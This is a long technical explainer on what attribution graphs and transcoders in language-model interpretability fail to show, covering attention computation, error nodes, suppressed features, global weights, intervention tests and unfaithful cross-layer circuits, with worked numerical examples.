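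A person also has to decide what would count against an explanation and check that the experiment really tests it. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible so that researchers can tell which explanations survived a test and which were never properly tested.

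## What do the graphs leave out?

An attribution graph leaves out why attention heads attended where they did, what caused the activity in its error nodes, and which features were inactive because something suppressed them. It also describes only one prompt. Pruning doesn't cause these gaps, so they remain in the full graph.

### Why a head attended to a token

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier name to features that promote "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. It shows that the model copied the name, which was already obvious, but not why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

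Older methods could explain why an attention head attends to a particular word in much simpler models. In a two-layer model without MLPs, an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out how they are computed. A large attention weight makes an edge strong, but no edge leads into the weight.

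In a second example, the model was asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it chose B. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)" and to a "say B" feature, but omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how the features directed attention.

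Ameisen and colleagues mostly published cases where attention was not the interesting part of the computation. They say that in many other cases, leaving out how attention patterns are computed made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Splitting attention scores between features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention with a method called QK attribution, where Q and K stand for query and key. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between positions i and j is

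score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ·W·x(j)

where x(i) and x(j) are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

a(m)·a(n)·v(m)ᵀ·W·v(n)

Here m is a feature at the reading position, n is a feature at the position it reads from, a is a feature's activation, and v is its vector. These terms, plus those for the biases and errors, add up exactly to the score. If each position has 200 active features, one score has 40,000 feature-pair terms, so the software lists them in order of size.

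The researcher also needs to know which heads carried an edge. Transcoder features may be several layers apart, and a signal can pass through a different head in each layer. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a signal has 33 options at each layer (one of the heads, or none), so five layers allow about 39 million routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting sparse-autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and can be divided among that layer's heads. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an edge may describe only small changes around the prompt being studied.

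For "Aunt Sally", the extended graph shows two stages. At the first "Sally", heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

To test the second stage, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where a selected group of heads used them to calculate attention scores. When they removed these features, the model suggested common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this effect, and they suspect that other heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to change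 fewer than half as many heads.

The heads that are important in the multiple-choice question tend to attend to "correct answer" features on any text, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features at option B and added them at A or C, and report that the model's responses supported this explanation.

Sometimes the whole explanation is which attention heads carry the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both graphs trace the answer back to similar features on "banana", which don't explain why the answers differ. Different heads carry the information in each case. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the scores of heads that lead to "Yes" and lowers the scores of heads that lead to "No". Pairing "red" with "banana" does the opposite.

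Kamath and colleagues then strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the yellow prompt, changing only these heads' queries. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first computes a banana's colour and then compares it with the question. The same heads also seem to help the model check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

QK attribution explains the score at one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Suppose three positions have scores of 3, 0 and 0. The first gets a weight of e³ ÷ (e³ + 1 + 1), or 0.91. If the second position's score rises to 5, the first position's weight falls to 0.12, although its own score and the feature pairs that produce it haven't changed. The software calculates the scores at every position, but a researcher still has to find the important competing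 positions by hand. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between tokens, which the features in the residual stream may not represent.

A list of the largest pairs doesn't show how much of the score they leave unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for the directions in a head's query and key vectors that encode a chosen property, such as a word's category. This method can then measure how much of each score those directions account for and how much remains.

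### Replacing the attention heads

A head may also not be a meaningful unit. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that a single behaviour can be spread across several heads, each of which also does other things. They call this attention superposition, by analogy with features spread over neurons. If they are right, the scores of any one head could be misleading.

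Their solution, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), is to attention what a transcoder is to an MLP. It learns to reproduce an attention layer's output using many narrow heads, most of them inactive at any token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, so its activity is one number that can be split exactly into contributions from earlier tokens.

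About a quarter of the learned units were spread over more than one original head. One unit, which helps repeat the word "you", was split almost equally between two heads. In the prompt "36+62=", three units carried the first number to the end. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

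He et al. simplified what the heads write much more than what determines where they attend. Shrinking the query and key vectors made reproduction worse, so they kept those vectors at full size and made groups of units share query and key weights. A Lorsa unit therefore shows clearly what moved between tokens, but explaining why it moved still requires QK attribution.

Complete replacement models combine the two. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can make graphs with such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, built the model by replacing the attention layers as well as the MLPs. The graphs show Lorsa units as triangles among the round transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows which earlier tokens the unit drew from and which features and pairs of features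 contributed most to its attention.

These graphs give attention its own node, with inputs that a reader can trace, whereas ordinary graphs hide it inside the edge from one feature to another. Lin and colleagues describe the tool but don't report how well its graphs predict the effects of interventions. Lorsa is also an approximation, so it adds errors and another way for the replacement to work differently from the original.

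*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes the more drastic approach of training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. On average, 90% of the attribution then came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", the relevant part involved five heads instead of more than forty. This makes attention much easier to study, but the graph describes the retrained model, which may not solve the problem the way the original did.

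### What is behind an error node?

In the World War II example, Kamath and colleagues also could not fully explain what had activated the "correct answer" features, even after explaining why the model attended to them. Some inputs came from features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

An error node enters the graph by subtraction. At each layer and token position, the software takes the MLP's actual output y and subtracts the transcoder's version ŷ:

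e = y − ŷ

The software then adds e back, and it feeds into later features like any other part of the stream, so the error node has outgoing edges. It has no incoming edges because the transcoder has no encoder vector for e that would show which earlier features caused it. The original MLP calculated the missing part from its input, but its non-linear functions don't divide the result among separate causes.

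Even a fairly small error can hide an important step. Suppose the MLP writes (5, 2) and the transcoder reproduces (4, 0). The error, (1, 2), has only about 17% of the squared length of the MLP's output. But a later feature that reads just the second entry gets all its input from the error, so the path from that feature back to the prompt ends at the error.

The largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Errors can dominate on unusual text. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku for an office macro to find passwords, but scrambled the request with misspellings and random capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could see refusal features at the end of the prompt but could not trace their origin. They think the transcoder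 did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training data.

Researchers know little about what these errors contain. Ameisen and colleagues offer a partial explanation, that the transcoder is too small to have a feature for every concept the model may know. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the model's internal vector could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. It also found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The errors therefore have some structure, but being able to predict an error doesn't give it a meaning that a person could write on a node.

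A smaller share of errors in the graph doesn't always mean the transcoder reproduces the model better. Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs, and the one that left the most variation unexplained had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute the high score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best design, because extra features give influence more routes around the error nodes.

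The error nodes also don't measure mistakes in the feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually much too coarse to account for exactly when and how strongly a feature is active, so even a graph with no error nodes could leave this unexplained.

### Features that stayed inactive

Sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature is inactive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model can answer a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name keeps these features inactive. If a familiar name suppresses them when the model lacks the information to answer, the model may make up an answer. The ordinary graph includes only active features, so it can't show the suppression.

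Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 5 from the question and −7 from features for Michael Jordan. Its total is −2, so it is inactive, and the graph omits the feature and its two incoming edges. If the question named an unknown person instead, the feature would receive only the 5 and become active.

Software can add an inactive feature to the graph and calculate its incoming edges, but the researcher has to know which one to add. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder for Haiku has up to 30 million features, and nearly all are inactive on any one prompt. To narrow the search, they compare pairs of prompts:

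1. Write two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as a question about Michael Jordan and one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.
2. Find the features that are active on at least one of the prompts.
3. Look for features that are active for Batkin but inactive for Jordan.
4. Add these to the Jordan graph and look for negative edges into them.

The comparison only finds differences between the chosen pair. A researcher who did not think to use an unknown name would not discover the "can't answer" features this way. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as a loss, because a main attraction of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

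They also suggest turning off active features one at a time and recording which inactive features become active. This would find the suppressed feature in the example, but it could miss a feature that more than one active feature suppresses. If two features each contributed −7, removing either would leave a total of −2, and the "can't answer" feature would remain inactive.

A feature can also be inactive because of how the transcoder divides up concepts. Ameisen and colleagues describe how specific features can take over part of a more general one, so that the general feature covers something like "US cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If that feature is inactive on "New York", a more specific feature may represent the idea of a US city instead, so the model has not necessarily suppressed it.

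### From one prompt to many

In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, the records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table. Transcoders may break up the helix because their training doesn't reward them for preserving geometry.

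One way to look beyond a single prompt is to use the weights of the replacement model, which stay the same for every input. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is

V(s, t) = (Σ D(s, ℓ))·E(t)

where D and E are again the decoder and encoder vectors, and the sum runs over the layers where s can write before t reads. Ignoring normalisation, multiplying V by the activation of s gives the part of the edge that goes straight through the residual stream, without passing through an attention head.

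This works well on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues selected features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums they had used to check their labels. Most connections between these features made sense. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5.

Such intermediate features are needed because a feature whose input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second can't detect every sum equal to 5 in one step without also responding to a wrong sum. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too.

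Many virtual weights are meaningless outside a narrow task because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors inevitably overlap. Two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them, but that connection never affects the model. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many had no clear relation to games.

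To reduce interference, they adjust each weight for how the two features behave on real text:

TWERA(s, t) = V(s, t) × E[a(s)·a(t)] ÷ E[a(t)]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. E is the average over many tokens, so the last two factors give the average activation of s, weighted towards tokens where t is strongly active. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many unrelated ones dropped out. The ranking still included another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee.

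The following invented numbers show how the correction can help and where it goes wrong.

| Relation of t to s | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation of s | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together, with a clear connection | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Often active together, with almost no connection | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Rarely active together, with a strong connection | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
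| s always keeps t inactive | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the meaningless weight in the first row, but ranks the almost unconnected pair in the third row above the strong connection in the fourth. Ameisen and colleagues likewise saw many tiny virtual weights receive high scores. The connection between two features that are often active together can therefore look important even when one has little direct effect on the other.

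The last row is another case of the Michael Jordan problem. If a familiar name always keeps a "can't answer" feature inactive, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a score of zero and treats it like interference.

TWERA also omits effects that pass through attention heads. A researcher could calculate separate weights for each head, but would still need to know when that head attends from one position to another. Effects can also pass through several heads in sequence. A general map of the features therefore requires first working out how to account for attention.

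A model's own weights can be hard to interpret even when each neuron has few connections. Lin and colleagues describe a project on OpenAI's weight-sparse model in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set individual weights to zero and measure how the predictions change on many samples of code. They compare the samples where the change is large with those where it is small. They aim to write, for each weight, a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters.

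## How is a reading tested, and can a clean graph be wrong?

A researcher tests a reading by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. A clean graph can still be wrong, because a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly while using different steps, and some common tests don't reveal the difference.

### Changing one feature

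Researchers have to test a reading in the original model. The graph describes the replacement model, so an experiment on that model would mostly repeat the arithmetic that produced the graph.

Suppose a graph contains a route from feature A to feature B, from B to feature C, and from C to the logit of a token. Ameisen and colleagues test such routes with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
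2. Choose a new activation for A, such as zero or the negative of its normal value.
3. Within a chosen range of layers, adjust the recorded MLP outputs by the change in what A writes there.
4. Run the model again with those outputs and all the attention patterns held fixed. The MLPs after the range respond normally.
5. Compare the new values of B, C and the logit with the graph's predictions.

Subtracting A's contribution at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose A writes 4 to layer 2 and 4 to layer 3, and in the original model layer 3 only copies what layer 2 wrote. Subtracting 4 at layer 2 already lowers layer 3's output from 4 to 0, so subtracting another 4 at layer 3 would leave −4. Constrained patching instead sets both outputs to 0.

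Constrained patching prevents features within the patched range from responding, so Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates those features and lets them affect one another. But each recalculation adds transcoder errors, and testing a single edge is harder because more features change.

### Why a direct edge nearly always passes

With attention fixed, the vector that A writes reaches B's layer through steps that hardly change. If A contributes 3 to B's input, reversing A's sign makes that contribution −3, so B's input falls by 6. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this result is nearly certain, and guaranteed if the patched range ends at B's layer.

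B is also not part of the original model. The researcher calculates its value by comparing the altered residual stream with B's encoder vector. So when B falls, the researcher learns little more than that they removed something B's encoder vector was sensitive to.

The effect on C is more informative. C falls as predicted only if the original MLP at B's layer responds to the altered stream by writing less of whatever B's decoder vector represents. The transcoder only imitates that MLP, so the prediction could be wrong.

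A large number of successful tests can therefore be weaker evidence than it sounds. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports 36,000 interventions on the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, across 300 conversations and three kinds of feature. The edge weights agreed substantially with the observed changes. This supports the linear approximation behind single edges, but the experiment did not test whether chains of several edges hold.

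### The sum 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. In the graph, one path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, with features such as "about 30" leading to one for sums near 92. The paths combine to give 95.

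If this is right, disrupting the last-digit path should make the last digit wrong but leave the approximate size unchanged. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features in turn.

| Features reversed | Last-digit path | Size path | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Normal | 95 |
| Ends in 6 | Suppressed | Mostly intact | 98 |
| Ends in 9 | Suppressed | Mostly intact | 91 |

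Reversing the approximate-size features did the opposite. It suppressed the size path and left the last-digit path alone.

Ameisen and colleagues advise taking numerical explanations of these answers "with a grain of salt". With the 6 removed, the model answers 98 and seems to add 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, removing the 9 should leave 6 + 6, which ends in 2, and the answer should be 92, but the model answered 91.

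From the graph, one could predict that the last digit would change and the leading 9 would stay, but not which digit would appear. Both answers fit that prediction. The idea that the model doubles the remaining digit explains only one of them, so a reader who saw only the 98 would think the graph much more precise than it is.

### Testing many features together

Researchers choose case studies partly because they work, so Ameisen and colleagues also made broader measurements. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the logit predicted this change better than its direct edge to the logit, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to prune the graph.

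For pairs of features, they then measured how much switching off the earlier feature changed the later one, and compared that with the graph's influence score. Averaged over the 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly, and 0 would mean that its ranking was unrelated to the measured one. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence score and no effect, or the reverse.

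The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether the graph gets signs right, because influence has no sign and the researchers used the absolute size of each effect. It also measures only how the effects rank, not whether each is as large as predicted. Some of the pairs are joined by direct edges, which are likely to pass the test anyway, so the correlation may be lower for pairs that affect each other only through several steps.

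A more demanding test checks the replacement model as a whole. Using their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in the original and in the version of the replacement model built for that prompt. They subtracted each model's normal activity from its altered activity to see how the change had spread, then compared the two resulting vectors layer by layer.

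One layer later, the vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and their squared difference was about 0.4 of the squared length. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 would give the same figure:

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

At that point, the replacement model seems to get the size of the effect roughly right but its direction partly wrong. Over later layers, the direction became gradually less accurate, and the size could be wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the fixed normalisation denominators don't adjust when the stream grows.

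Larger transcoders reproduce the MLP outputs better, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. They were more accurate one layer after the change, but their errors built up a little faster.

These results seem to conflict with the successful case studies, probably in part because the case studies use a weaker test. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features, check only whether later groups rise or fall, and pick the range of layers with the strongest effect. A graph can pass such a test and still misstate the size of individual effects. Their measurements also give more reason to trust claims about the next few layers than claims about a chain that runs through most of the model.

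### When other parts compensate

A correct graph can also fail a test, because other parts of the model may compensate for the part the researcher removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this compensation after the removal of attention layers and calls it surprising. Nobody removes layers from a model in normal use, so the ability to compensate looks like a waste of parameters. If removing a layer changes little, the layer may be unimportant, or later layers may have taken over its work.

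*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from other text. Later parts of the model compensated for the change, but the compensation was imperfect and noisy. Some of it came from a small number of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier parts have written.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no backup has to switch on. In their account, some later parts, which they call counterweights, always push against an earlier part, and removing the earlier part stops the push.

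Their main task was to judge statements true or false, using four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues adjusted these core neurons in steps instead of just switching them off. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal activation, λ = −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They predicted that a later part's contribution to the right answer would follow a straight line:

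E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the strength of its response to the core neurons. A counterweight has a negative γ.

Suppose the core contributes 10 to the right answer and a counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −4. Normally the total is 10 − 4 = 6. At λ = 0, both contributions are 0, so the total falls by 6. The fall is smaller than 10 because the counterweight has stopped subtracting 4. A researcher who knows only that the core contributed 10 might wrongly conclude that another component supplied the missing 4.

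Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads within reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The proportions may not be typical, because the researchers chose neurons and directions whose output vocabulary included words for truth or falsehood. The straight line stopped fitting when they pushed the core beyond λ = −1.

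The two kinds of compensation would look different in an attribution graph. A counterweight is active on the normal run, so it can appear as a node with a negative effect on the answer. A backup that becomes active only after the intervention would be absent, like the suppressed "can't answer" features. Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that researchers could predict some compensation from a signed graph, but not from influence scores, which discard signs.

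Redundancy among transcoder features causes a similar problem. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most cross-layer features had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. A null result for one feature is therefore weak evidence against a graph. Suppressing the whole group is a better test, and recording which other features changed can show whether they compensated.

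### Same output, different steps

Even if every prediction about the output comes true, the graph may describe the wrong steps. Two programs can sort a list identically using different algorithms, and training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP's output whether or not it uses the MLP's method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

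The original network takes a list of numbers and makes each one positive. It does this with two ReLU units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each number in a list has its own pair of units, so no number affects another. In the training data, each number is zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learns almost exactly the right units.

Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and writes p as its output. With convenient numbers, the feature is

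u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

On p, the sum is 3, so u is 1 and the output is correct. The original network has nothing that recognises p. The transcoder learned its feature for p because it was trained to use few active features, and this way p activates one feature instead of three. The ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they stayed inactive on p.

An attribution graph for p would wrongly show x₂ contributing to the first output. Changing x₂ to 0.5 reveals the mistake. The original network then gives (1, 0.5, 1), but if u is the only active feature, u falls to 0.5 and the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

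The derivatives differ even on p itself. In the original network, the first output has a derivative of 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂ and x₃, whereas in the transcoder all three are 1. Olah therefore tried penalizing any difference between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's during training. The false feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for those three numbers were still slightly off.

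He presents this result as preliminary and names two difficulties. A transcoder might learn to manipulate its derivatives without computing the output the right way. Matching the MLP's derivatives exactly may also not be desirable if the MLP spreads each concept over many neurons, because some of its derivatives would then reflect unrelated concepts that share those neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of public per-layer transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. Most of the agreement with the MLP came from features that nearly copy a single neuron. In late layers, a selection of the MLP's most active neurons matched its derivatives at least as well as the whole transcoder did. With a small trained correction, such neurons also gave output probabilities closer to the original model's than the transcoder did, even though they reproduced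 the MLP's output less accurately. Olah's point about shared neurons means the mismatch doesn't prove the other features false. Still, low reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a transcoder works like the layer it replaces.

### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because a feature in an early layer can write the output of a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this failure with a hand-built network of two MLP layers.

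The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1. It has to detect whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. Each pair that differs therefore adds 1 to the sum, and i is 1 only when both pairs differ.

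The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure to be sparse, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features did everything. Four of them each recognised one complete input for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four handled inputs in which a pair matched. A simplified version of one recognising feature is

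u = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. A graph built from such features would show several one-step routes from the inputs to the answer, as if the network had memorised a table. It would omit the step from e, f, g and h to i. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network found that step, because its second-layer features had to produce i from the first layer's output.

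### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the original method uses three active units (e, g and i), while the shortcut uses only u. Both reproduce the outputs exactly, so training that rewards sparsity favours the shortcut.

Writing to more layers adds little to the transcoder's training penalty. If training only limits the number of active features, an extra decoder vector adds nothing. Ameisen and colleagues also penalise the size of the decoder vectors, but they concatenate all of a feature's vectors and measure the length of the result. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 9. The penalty also levels off as the length grows, so writing to extra layers adds even less.

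This discount is useful when a model carries one signal through many layers, as it may in the Copenhagen chain. But it also applies when an early feature skips a calculation the model actually performs, and the training objective does not distinguish the two cases.

The toy network proves that the shortcut can happen, but not that it is common. Replacing several steps with one usually takes many more features, since each combination of inputs may need its own. A network can easily memorise a table of 16 inputs, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to memorise.

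### Which tests would expose it?

Suppressing u would not expose the error. If the patch covers only the first layer, it removes e and g, and the original second layer then sets i to 0. If the patch covers both layers, it sets i to 0 directly. The shortcut graph also predicts 0 in both cases, so it passes the test.

A useful test must either change the intermediate values without changing the inputs, or use inputs for which the two methods disagree. The table compares the original network with a shortcut made of four features like u. The input is (1, −1, 1, −1) unless a row gives another.

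| Test | i in the original network | i according to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress u | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off the second MLP | 0 | 0 |
| Erase e and g before the second layer reads them | 0 | 1 |
| Insert e = 1 and g = 1 when both pairs match | 1 | 0 |
| Use the new input (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Switching off the second MLP doesn't help, because the shortcut also writes i as part of that layer's output. Erasing e and g works because it breaks the link between the layers. If the second layer depends on those values, i disappears, but if the first layer's features supply i directly, it should remain.

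In a public discussion of the work, one reader suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers liked the test but wanted a stricter standard. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their answers would match on every input, but intervening on their intermediate values could tell them apart.

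Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since a single layer could solve the whole problem. The reply was that the transcoder is supposed to show how this network solves it, and this network uses two steps. That seems right for anyone who wants to predict the effect of changing e or g. Someone who only wants the answers to the 16 inputs would lose nothing by using the shortcut.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

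The evidence from real language models is suggestive but mixed. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. We would expect this difference if early features in the cross-layer transcoder were performing the computation of later ones.

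Zhuo and colleagues found a less extreme pattern in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their cross-layer transcoder averaged 10 active features per layer. Layer 3 had 13.8, although its output is easy to reproduce, and the last layer had only 0.9. But the peak was 14.4, in layer 16. Early features seem to do some of the later layers' work, but they do not do most of it in every model.

The unfaithful-circuits researchers also compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With cross-layer transcoders, nearly all the contribution to the top logit came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the model. Different groups had trained these transcoders, so the ability to write across layers may not be the only cause of the difference. Even a correct graph would show an early contribution for a signal that the model computes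 early and then maintains.

Their most detailed example is the MIT software licence, in which Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling", and another promotes present-tense verbs, so together they produce "sell". The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer graph, which runs mostly from features in the first two layers to features for "sell". The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised content, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation.

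The researchers then tested the verb features and found them active on 11 of 20 other prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar change worked on a licence the researchers had made up. The features therefore appear to control verb form in more than one text, which is evidence against a graph that leaves them out.

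A reader objected that one transcoder might just have missed one feature. The researchers answered that the training objective encourages this kind of omission, but said they needed more cases. They conceded that nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the cross-layer graph could be right about memorisation and the per-layer graph could contain steps that the model doesn't use.

They suggest measuring each decoder vector's length separately in the penalty, so that a feature would no longer get a reduced penalty for writing to many layers. A reader who briefly tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as the next five. That would rule out the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

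The most direct way to test a disputed graph is to block what one layer passes to the next and see whether the behaviour survives. This works in the toy network because e, f, g and h each have their own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can erase one without affecting the others. It is harder in a language model, where features overlap, so erasing one may damage others, and later parts of the model may compensate for the loss.

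Another way to test transcoders is to use a language model whose working parts are already known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so that each MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer with the same number of features and the same limit of eight. It reproduced the layer's output with only about 1% error, but it recovered the vectors that make up that output much less accurately. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder.

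## How much does the picture change with the method and the settings?

Two careful researchers can draw quite different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, even if only their example prompts differ. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Suppose each researcher finds 10 edges and 6 are the same. Together they found 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 different edges, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. For an overlap of at least 0.8, they would have to share at least 9 of their 10 edges (9/11 = 0.82).

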